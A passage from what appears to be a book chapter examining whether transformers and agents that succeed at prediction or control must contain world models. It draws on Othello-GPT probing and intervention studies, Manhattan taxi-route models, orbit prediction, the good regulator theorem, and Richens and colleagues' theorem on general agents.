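*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a less contrived way to save dimensions. Shai and colleagues ran five small processes side by side, three versions of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk, and gave each combination of their symbols its own token, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. The general linear model for the whole needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 numbers, one of them fixed by the rest, so the joint beliefs vary in 242 dimensions.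 But the parts are independent, so a predictor can keep a separate two-dimensional belief about each and multiply the probabilities when it needs them. This takes only 10 dimensions, and Shai and colleagues prove that it loses no information.

The transformers learned the smaller version. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, where the joint version would have needed 135, and the parts lay in subspaces at right angles to one another. The main network had 120 activations per position, too few for all 242 dimensions of the joint version, but a network with 480 gave similar results, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

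This also corrects an inference that Shai and colleagues drew in 2024. They took their results to strongly suggest that a network with the lowest possible error needs as many dimensions as the smallest generating model has states. That may hold if the network has to represent its beliefs about the whole process linearly, but a network that can multiply needs far fewer dimensions.

Training seems to favour representing the parts separately even when this reduces accuracy. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues added a dependence between the parts, so separate beliefs lose some information and an ideal predictor needs the larger representation. The networks still learned separate beliefs first, then gradually used more dimensions as training continued. Someone who inferred the representation from what perfect prediction requires would have described these networks wrongly for much of their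 training.

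## From legal moves and valid routes to a board or a map

The state of a board game is the position on the board, which is easier to picture than a belief state about a hidden process. The best-known argument from a transformer's success to a world model is about the board game Othello.

"World model" has two meanings in this debate. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers who study the insides of networks now mostly use the term for a representation from which one can reconstruct the current state. In reinforcement learning, it means a model of how states change. A representation of an Othello position is a world model in the first sense. A law of gravity is one in the second sense, and so is a street map, because it specifies where each turn leads.

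### The argument from legal moves

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

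In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each playable square, and the training data didn't describe the board or the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the move that the first version rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

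These results suggest a simple argument. Othello-GPT nearly always predicts a legal move, and which moves are legal depends on the board, so Othello-GPT must represent the board.

The success does rule out one rival explanation, that the model was replaying memorised games. Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The retrained model still erred only 0.02% of the time on sequences it couldn't have seen.

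But this success doesn't show that the model has to represent the board. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and the score counts only the model's top choice, so a system could do well by always finding one legal move. A transformer can look back at the whole list of moves, so it could also check each candidate move separately, working out the colours of only the few discs that matter for that move, without ever assembling a full position.

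### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than the rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra non-linear layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and about 26% on the untrained one.

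*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry as with the carry, that the probe may have computed the result itself. The poor score on the untrained network is some evidence against this, but the trained network might only supply better inputs for the probe's own calculation.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed the worry by changing the labels. Linear probes trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, were up to 99.6% accurate.

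The labels matter so much because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums. Suppose the activations record which discs belong to the player about to move and which colour that player has. A disc is black if it is mine and I am black, or if it is yours and I am white. No weighted sum of the two yes-or-no facts can express that condition. A linear probe for black and white could still identify the empty squares, about 53% of the board, and guess the colours of the rest. It would then be right about 76% of the time. The actual linear probes scored between 75% and 80%.

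A probe might also score well by reading only who placed each disc and ignoring later changes of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by comparing the probe with a baseline board on which no disc ever flips. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the activations contain the results of the flips.

To find out whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Errors averaged 0.12 per case with the intervention and 2.68 in the same comparison without it.

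They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the model averaged 0.06 errors with the intervention and 2.59 without it. These boards provide the best evidence, because the model cannot have learned how to respond to them from its training games. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler intervention, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer.

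The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board rests almost entirely on inspection of its internals. Its success at predicting legal moves suggested what to look for and ruled out the possibility that it had only memorised games. Probes then showed that the network contained information about the board, and interventions showed that the model used it.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the model doesn't always seem to need the full board to predict legal moves. They compared the earliest layer at which the probe got every square right with the earliest at which the model's predictions matched the full set of legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions were often right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game there are few empty squares and most of them are playable, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet editing the board representation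 in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors per case against 1.988. The network apparently has more than one way to find a legal move. Perfect success late in the game would therefore be weak evidence that a network represents the board, even though this one does.

### A board computed by local rules

A sceptic might say that Othello-GPT has only a large collection of local rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence for something like this. It describes many independent decision rules, each confined to a small part of the board.

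One such rule might be that if I have just played C4, you hold D4 and I hold E4, then D4 becomes mine. A person would learn a single rule that covers every square and direction, whereas the network may have learned thousands of special cases. The best guess in the report is that the network has only these special cases, although a single succinct algorithm could be working alongside them.

The rules in the report compute the state of the board, so they can be how the network arrives at a board representation, though they are sometimes taken as evidence against a world model. A real alternative to a board representation would be rules that go straight from the list of moves to the legal replies. The interventions are evidence against that as a full explanation, because changing the represented board changes the replies.

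The local rules do cast doubt on the claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this stronger claim, attributing to the network a hidden model of both the rules and the board state. Thousands of special cases might agree with the real rule on almost every position in a random game and still get some rare positions wrong. But the network has no built-in way to apply one rule at every square, so even a faithful version of the general rule might look like many local copies. The 2024 report doesn't settle which of these is closer to the truth.

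*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding, which is roughly matching a model's features to the board without labelled examples. The models' board features were also very similar. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier work. The results support the modest claim that training on Othello tends to produce a representation of the board, whatever the architecture, but they don't help with the question about rules, because all seven models might compute the board from special cases.

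The AI researcher Andrew Ng drew a much larger conclusion from the Othello work. He took it to support the view that large language models build world models, and connected this with a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) finds that the interventions support the claim that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board that plays a role in its predictions. Ng is right about Othello-GPT if "understanding" means having and using such a representation, but any stronger sense requires further evidence, which calling the representation a world model doesn't provide.

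### Testing a map from the outside

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that need only a model's outputs. They based the tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, because distinguishing two states may take a long continuation.

One of their examples is a variant of Connect-4, which we can shrink to two columns that hold two discs each. A move is L or R, for the column that receives the disc. A program that chooses between L and R by coin toss has no information about the board, but its first two moves are always legal. With seven columns that each hold a thousand discs, a program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

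The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. LR and RL both leave one disc in each column, so the same continuations should be acceptable after either. A model fails if it accepts a continuation after one sequence and rejects it after the other.

The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states, such as L and R. Either move is legal after both, so the next move alone can't distinguish them. LL can, because it is legal after R but would overfill the left column after L. A model passes if it accepts LL after R and rejects it after L.

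The coin-tossing program accepts everything, so it passes every compression test and fails every distinction test. A model that treated each sequence as a separate state could do the opposite, which is why Vafa and colleagues use both tests. Trained models rarely give a move a probability of exactly zero, so a model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each move in it a probability above 1%.

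They applied the tests to three transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which they generated from data on taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave the origin, the destination and a series of compass directions. One model was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths through simulated traffic, and one on random walks. All three chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

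The models scored differently on the other tests. Compression and distinction scores range from 0 to 1. The last two columns show how often each model produced a valid route, first undisturbed and then when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
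| Shortest paths in traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model was much more robust. Its share fell to 74% when random detours replaced three quarters of the turns, and to 51% when each replacement was instead the legal turn the model had rated least likely.

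Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They collected 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and used a program to build a street map on which those routes would be possible. The program added imaginary streets only where real ones could not account for a route. Even for the random-walk model, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

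A model with a good map might have produced the same flawed reconstruction by making a few random mistakes. To test this, Vafa and colleagues corrupted correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors aren't just random slips in transcription. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

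### A good map used badly

This reverses the argument about Othello by inferring from a model's failure that it lacks a structure. The inference needs the separate premise that a model with a correct map wouldn't fail in this way. That premise is far from obvious, because a tourist with a correct map can still take wrong turns if she is mistaken about where she is.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that failures can come from factors unrelated to the ability in question. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that the model trained on random walks failed for this kind of reason. They looked for a map in its activations and found one.

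They represented each intersection by the model's average activations there. From these averages they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. Then, when the taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced the representation of its intersection with that of another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. In a sample of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that was right for the substituted intersection 93% of the time. It chose that turn 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead, and never without an edit.

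The evidence for streets is somewhat weaker. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's representation, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

A model with this map still produces impossible routes. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of these errors to localisation, the model's record of where the taxi is. The model packs more than 4,500 intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, another intersection can interfere, and the model may choose a turn that would be legal there.

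The signal weakens most when a ride has already taken at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, 5.4% did, because those rides were much longer than the training rides. Forced detours also push the taxi into such positions.

The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, and 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection, and the failures arose later, during the continuation. When they kept the initial routes and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model's position at the start of the continuation was still correct in nearly every case. A low score therefore doesn't show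 that the model mistook one intersection for two.

Localisation doesn't explain everything, though. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours from 63% to 72%. Either something else caused the remaining failures or the reinforcement was imperfect.

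By the same measures, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on routes in traffic, though both models had a usable representation of the direction of the destination. Vafa and colleagues' verdict still looks right for these other two models, which produced near-perfect routes without a good map.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers a map if it accepts exactly the routes the map allows. Nothing found inside the random-walk model could show that it meets that standard. But the standard applies to outputs, so it measures the reliability of the whole system. Anyone who wants to know whether the system contains a map has to examine its internals.

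*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) makes a more technical criticism of the tests. It objects that the probability threshold is ad hoc, because the choice of threshold determines which sequences the model counts as accepting. It proposes searching instead for valid sequences after which the model predicts an invalid move. One such sequence proves that the model is not entirely correct, so there is no need to define everything the model accepts. This is a cleaner way to show that a model is imperfect, but the inference from an error to a missing map remains as doubtful as before.

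### Planets without gravity

A network may also succeed at one task but fail at another that depends on the same structure. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of motion and gravity that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that could predict orbits as Kepler did had also learned Newton's laws.

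Researchers simulated planets moving around suns according to Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict their positions. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. They then retrained it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. If the model had already learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force in other cases.

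Its predictions of the force were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit data, to find the law the predictions implied. The formulas did not resemble Newton's and changed with the sample of data.

The argument from success was weak here because Kepler could predict the planets without Newton's law. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's description was enough. If a model trained on planets that noticeably disturb each other predicted their motion well, there would be better reason to expect it to have learned a force law, though it might still make the predictions another way.

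The experiment is what Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. It retrains the model on small artificial datasets and examines how the model generalises, whereas an ordinary probe reads activations. With Othello, for example, one can give every board a random label of 0 or 1 and retrain the model on a few labelled games. A model that generalises according to the board should then give the same label to any two games that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to games that lead to different boards.

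The Othello models instead tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike. In the two-column game, a model that did this would confuse the state after L with the state after R.

This result is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which show that a model uses the board to predict moves. The retraining experiment instead shows which similarities between games guide a model when it learns something new from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues report that models with higher scores on their test are also better at learning new tasks that depend on the state.

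The result is still poor evidence that the board isn't represented. In the taxi model trained on random walks, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar but distinct representations. If boards are represented in the same way, a model retrained on a few examples might generalise from the legal moves and ignore the finer differences between boards. Similarly, the orbit model might contain information about forces in a form that it doesn't learn to use during brief retraining. Its poor predictions show only that it didn't use any such information.

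### What the successes covered

The taxi model trained on shortest paths succeeded on efficient routes. A driver who takes only such routes never has to recover from a wrong turn, so they tested only a small part of what a map of Manhattan specifies. The forced detours tested another part, and the model failed almost at once.

The championship version of Othello-GPT had a similar weakness. Experts play sensible moves, so many legal positions never come up in their games. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to both original Othello models, which had looked much alike on the next-move test and the usual probes. The championship version scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction, measured by recall, while the version trained on random games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the championship version completed 5% of its games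 without an illegal move, and the other version completed 97%.

Success in random games is therefore much better evidence for a board than success in expert games, because random play also reaches the strange positions. But the network errs more often after a pass, which happens when a player has no legal move and isn't marked in the training data. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, the random-game version predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of those after a pass, an error rate more than 20 times as high.

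For that model, the inference to a board went beyond what producing legal next moves required, and interventions later confirmed it. The further inference to the general rules of Othello is in doubt because of the evidence of local rules. The taxi model trained on random walks was observed to succeed mostly on short trips, about nine turns from origin to destination, while the inferred map covered all of Manhattan. Inspection found most of that map, but the model couldn't use it reliably on long journeys. The orbit model successfully predicted only the positions of planets on ellipses, and neither its predictions nor its later retraining gives any reason to attribute a law of gravity to it.

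## From achieving many goals to a model of the environment

The taxi models had only one kind of task, finding a route to a destination. We might draw a stronger conclusion about a system that can pursue a wide range of goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that any agent that does well enough at enough goals must have learned a world model in the second sense, a model of how states change.

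### The good regulator theorem

The best-known earlier attempt to prove something similar comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anything that controls a system has to model it. They thought this would tell us something about the brain, because the brain regulates its owner's survival.

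In their setup, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. For example, a groundskeeper has to keep a stadium's pitch dry using a sliding roof. The weather is the system, opening or closing the roof is the response, and a wet or dry pitch is the outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. The outcome doesn't have to be desirable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which would count as a good regulator.

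Suppose the regulator responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. It could still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this gains nothing, and Conant and Ashby call it unnecessary complexity. Without this randomness, the regulator gives exactly one response to each state.

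In one example, the system has three equally likely states, and the regulator chooses its response by coin toss in one of them. The usual outcome occurs five times in six, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always gives the better response in that state, the entropy falls to zero. A later proof, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, also covers outcomes that are partly random.

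Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators responds to each state in a fixed way. They call such a regulator a model because its responses are a function of the system's states. They concede that unnecessarily complex regulators may be just as good without being models, so the "every" in their title is an overstatement.

Conant and Ashby's definition of "model" is a bigger problem. A groundskeeper who keeps the stadium roof shut in all weather always has a dry pitch. His response is constant, and a constant is trivially a function of the weather, so by their definition he models the weather without ever looking outside. Richens and colleagues make this objection to the theorem. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copied the system's state to its output would also count as a model, because the proof assumes that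 the regulator observes that state directly.

Wentworth then looks for conditions under which a regulator does have to hold a model. His regulator receives some data about the system and stores a summary of them. It learns only later which of many possible decisions it has to make. It must always make the best decision the data allow, and its summary must be as short as possible.

Suppose we watch someone toss one of the two coins from the earlier example, either the fair one or the one that lands heads 90% of the time, and will later have to bet on which it is. If we know the bet will be at even odds, our note only has to record which coin is more likely. The probability that the coin is biased is 76% after two heads and 85% after three, so the note can be the same in both cases. But if the bet could be at any odds, some bets will be worth taking at 85% but not at 76%, so the note has to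 distinguish the two cases. Wentworth proves that if the later decisions are varied enough, the shortest adequate note encodes exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states given the data.

The reasoning resembles the Myhill–Nerode theorem, because two sets of data that may call for different decisions later need different notes. The note has to contain the probabilities however long it is, and requiring it to be short only excludes extra information.

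### Control without a model

Others have argued that intelligent behaviour needs far less internal representation. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. An agent that can check the world whenever it needs to may not need an internal copy.

Tim van Gelder's example from the 1990s is the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens again. The governor does not measure the speed, compare it with a target or calculate how far to turn the valve, although a modern engineer might have designed a device that did. Van Gelder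 also denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because each continually affects the other.

That last claim is doubtful. The angle controls the valve properly only because it carries information about the speed, which is enough to make it a representation as we have defined the term. But nothing in the governor predicts how the engine will respond to a heavier load or to more steam, so it controls the engine without a model of how states change.

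Conant and Ashby consider this kind of regulation primitive because it corrects an error only after it has occurred, so some variation always remains. Their example of better regulation is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin detects the cold and its body produces more heat. But a fixed reflex could do this without predicting anything.

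In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied that examples like the governor come from tasks that demand little representation. They called two other kinds of problem "representation-hungry". One kind involves things that are absent or merely possible, such as next year's holiday. The other requires treating physically dissimilar things alike, such as all the valuable objects in a house. The governor faces neither problem, because the engine's speed is always present and physically moves its arms.

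If Clark and Toribio are right, whether success requires representation depends on the task. Richens and colleagues specify a set of tasks for which they prove that success requires information about how the environment changes.

### Environments, goals and agents

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and that action. They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities with limited error. They assume that the probabilities never change, that the agent can see the whole state, that it can get from any state to any other, and that it has at least two actions to choose from.

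The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

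The agent is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every goal and every history of states and actions. Its failure rate, δ, is measured against the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves some goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.04 must achieve it at least 0.96 × 80% = 76.8% of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained, except that it doesn't choose actions at random.

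This success premise is much more precise than "the agent is good at many things", but it is very demanding, because the goals up to depth n include many that nobody would set.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot can press a worn switch that starts a machine 30% of the time, and we want to learn that figure from the robot's behaviour alone. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a green button first and then start the machine at most k times in ten attempts, or press a red button first and then start it more than k times in ten. It can take as long as it likes between attempts.

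Each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, so the robot can't affect the number of starts after it presses a button. It can only improve its chances by picking the more likely alternative. The probability of at most two starts in ten attempts is 38%, and the probability of at most three is 65%, so a perfect robot presses red when k is 2 and green when k is 3. We can increase k from 0 and see when the robot switches to green. If it switches at 3, the probability of a start must be between about 26% and 36%. With 100 attempts and a switch at 30, it must be between about 29.6% and 30.6%.

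An imperfect robot may choose the less likely of two alternatives when they are almost equally likely, but δ limits the error. With a δ of 0.04, the robot can choose an alternative only if it is at least 96% as likely as the other, so its choice still switches near the right place. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment. A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, because it has one sub-goal for the button and two for each attempt.

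Theorem 1 states how accurate the resulting estimates must be. If an agent's failure rate is at most δ for all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, then its policy determines an estimate of each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for some values of P, δ and n.

| True probability | Failure rate | Depth 50 | Depth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
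| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the estimate derived from a good agent lies between about 0.40 and 0.60 at depth 50, and between about 0.47 and 0.53 at depth 500. When δ is small and n is large, a separate calculation gives an error that shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

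An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may achieve its goals only a tenth as often as the best agent could, but its policy still determines an accurate model if the goals are deep enough. This is because, with a large number of attempts, one of the two alternatives is almost impossible unless k is close to the expected number of starts. The agent can't choose that alternative, because it would then achieve the goal less than a tenth as often as the best agent could.

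The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a probability of 0.01 and a good agent at depth 50, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability. The agent may treat an accident that happens one time in a hundred as if it never happened, or as if it happened three times in a hundred. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents don't have to learn unlikely transitions. They also hope that models extracted from agents will help people check whether an agent's plans are safe, and rare accidents matter a great deal in such checks.

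### Agents with only immediate goals

At depth 1 the formula gives no limit, because it divides by zero. This could be a weakness of the proof, or it could mean that agents with such goals don't need a model. Richens and colleagues settle the question in Theorem 2 for agents whose goals concern only the state and action immediately after their first action.

For each goal, an agent like this takes the action most likely to achieve it immediately. If it pulls lever A rather than lever B to start the machine, we learn that A is at least as likely to work as B, but not whether the probabilities are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. They could even be equal, and the proof uses this possibility. In an environment where every action has the same effects, every policy is equally good, so even a perfect agent's policy is compatible with any value of P.

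Choosing between at most k starts and more than k starts is different. Both alternatives depend on the same probability, so the choice reveals how large it is. An agent with only immediate goals still has to know which action is best for each outcome. This is knowledge of the environment, but not a world model as Richens and colleagues define it.

### Recovering a model from a trained agent

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

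With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for agents with 10,000. At depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. At every depth and level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals. Their worst failure rate was therefore 1, so Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about them. The procedure still worked as long as their average failure rate on deep goals was low.

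However, an appendix describes the agents as model-based. Each one estimated the environment's probabilities from its experience and used these estimates to plan. The recovery procedure had no access to the estimates, so the experiment shows that we can recover a model from behaviour. But it doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model comes to contain one, which is the disputed case.

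The remaining errors seem to be mostly the agents' own mistakes, which the procedure recovered along with what they had learned correctly. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If a typical outcome has a probability of 0.2, estimating it from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, which is almost exactly the error in the recovered model.

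### What it means to contain a model

An agent could be just a table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. We could apply the same procedure to this agent and work out the environment's probabilities, even though no part of the table stores a probability or predicts a state, and the agent only looks up the entry for its current goal and history. Theorem 1 applies equally to this agent and to one that plans ahead with a simulator.

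For a realistic environment, the table would be far too large to build. As with ten-digit addition, we can argue that a network of limited size must use something more compact. But this argument doesn't show that the compact thing is a predictor, or that the agent uses it to choose actions.

Theorem 1 establishes only the weakest of the claims we distinguished about the carry in addition, that the behaviour determines the information. We learn more from that claim here, because anyone can work out the carry from the problem and the correct answer, but the robot's goal does not include the number 30%. The robot has to press a button before it has tried the switch, so its information about the switch must already be in it somehow, from its training or its design.

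The proof depends on goals for which the first action decides everything. If the robot could try the switch a few times before choosing a button, it wouldn't need to know anything about the switch in advance. It could use the world as its own model, as Brooks suggested. Instead, it has to choose according to the number of future starts, which is the kind of absent thing Clark and Toribio had in mind. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent will have to learn as it goes along where it can't feasibly learn a model beforehand.

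Their main caveat is that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They also make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A method is model-free if it trains a policy without building a model to plan with. The theorem implies that if such a method produces a sufficiently general agent, the agent will have learned the environment's probabilities anyway, so the method has not avoided the difficulty of learning them. It doesn't imply that model-free methods must fail, though one of the paper's headings, "No model-free path to general agents", is easy to read that way.

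Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. In that broad sense, learning that an agent contains a world model tells us what information it has but very little about how it works.

### Interventions and causal models

To find out whether an agent uses the information it has, researchers normally have to intervene, for example by editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. Richens and colleagues warn that this test can be circular. The test counts as evidence for a world model if the agent then behaves as if the world had changed. But they argue that an agent that behaves well under such changes must already have a causal world model, so a researcher who assumes that it will behave well has assumed what the test was supposed to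 show.

The warning is fair for anyone who makes that assumption, but the work on Othello didn't need to make it. Li and colleagues measured whether the network's predictions fitted the edited board, which they could have failed to do. We can treat the result as a further success premise, about what the network does when someone alters its activations, and it needs the same care as any other.

The argument for circularity relies on an earlier theorem by two of the four authors. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which is a model of which variables affect which. The 2025 theorem is about new goals in the same environment, and Richens and colleagues explain that achieving these requires less knowledge than adapting to changes in the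 environment.

Suppose a control panel has two lights that change in the same step, and one of them controls the other. An agent that knows how likely each combination of lights is after each action can plan for any goal. It doesn't need to know which light controls the other, since almost any set of probabilities fits both possibilities. The difference matters when someone disconnects one of the lights, because the remaining light is affected only if the disconnected one controlled it.

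### Randomness and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent doesn't act at random and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

The surprising result for agents with a failure rate of 0.9 depends on their never choosing at random. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the green and red buttons, it achieves the goal half the time. Even the best agent can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5, yet its choices reveal nothing about the switch. Cifuentes proves that an agent that randomises still reveals the probabilities if its failure rate is below 0.5, though less precisely. For an even chance and a δ of 0.04, his limit on the error is about 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.04 at depth 501, compared with 0.10 and 0.03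 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomise. We can ask the robot to choose between starting the machine once and failing to start it several times in a row. If the switch works 30% of the time, the probability of three failures in a row is 34%, and the probability of four is 24%. A good robot prefers three failures to one start, and one start to four failures. From these two choices we can conclude that the probability of a start is between about 28% and 32%.

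Cifuentes's result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. He calls this somewhat counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the environment's real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. There is also no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the switch and press it, and will keep doing so until it has made all its attempts. It needs information about the environment only for its first choice, when it decides which alternative is more likely.

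If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, the result would not hold in general. When every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the environment's probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the policy. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow agents were penalised.

His explanation points to a weakness in the original argument. Its goals are close to being questions about probabilities, so we can more or less read the answers from an agent's success. A maintenance robot might repair machines and find engineers very reliably without ever facing such a goal. Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably support the same conclusion, but leave identifying them to future work. Until someone identifies them, we can't apply the theorem to an agent just because it is good at the tasks people usually give it.

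### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Leonard Savage had earlier linked behaviour to beliefs by proving that if someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, they choose as if maximising expected benefit given some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the person has learned anything true, since we might be able to assign beliefs even to an agent that acts completely at random. Their own theorem, by contrast, recovers the environment's actual probabilities.

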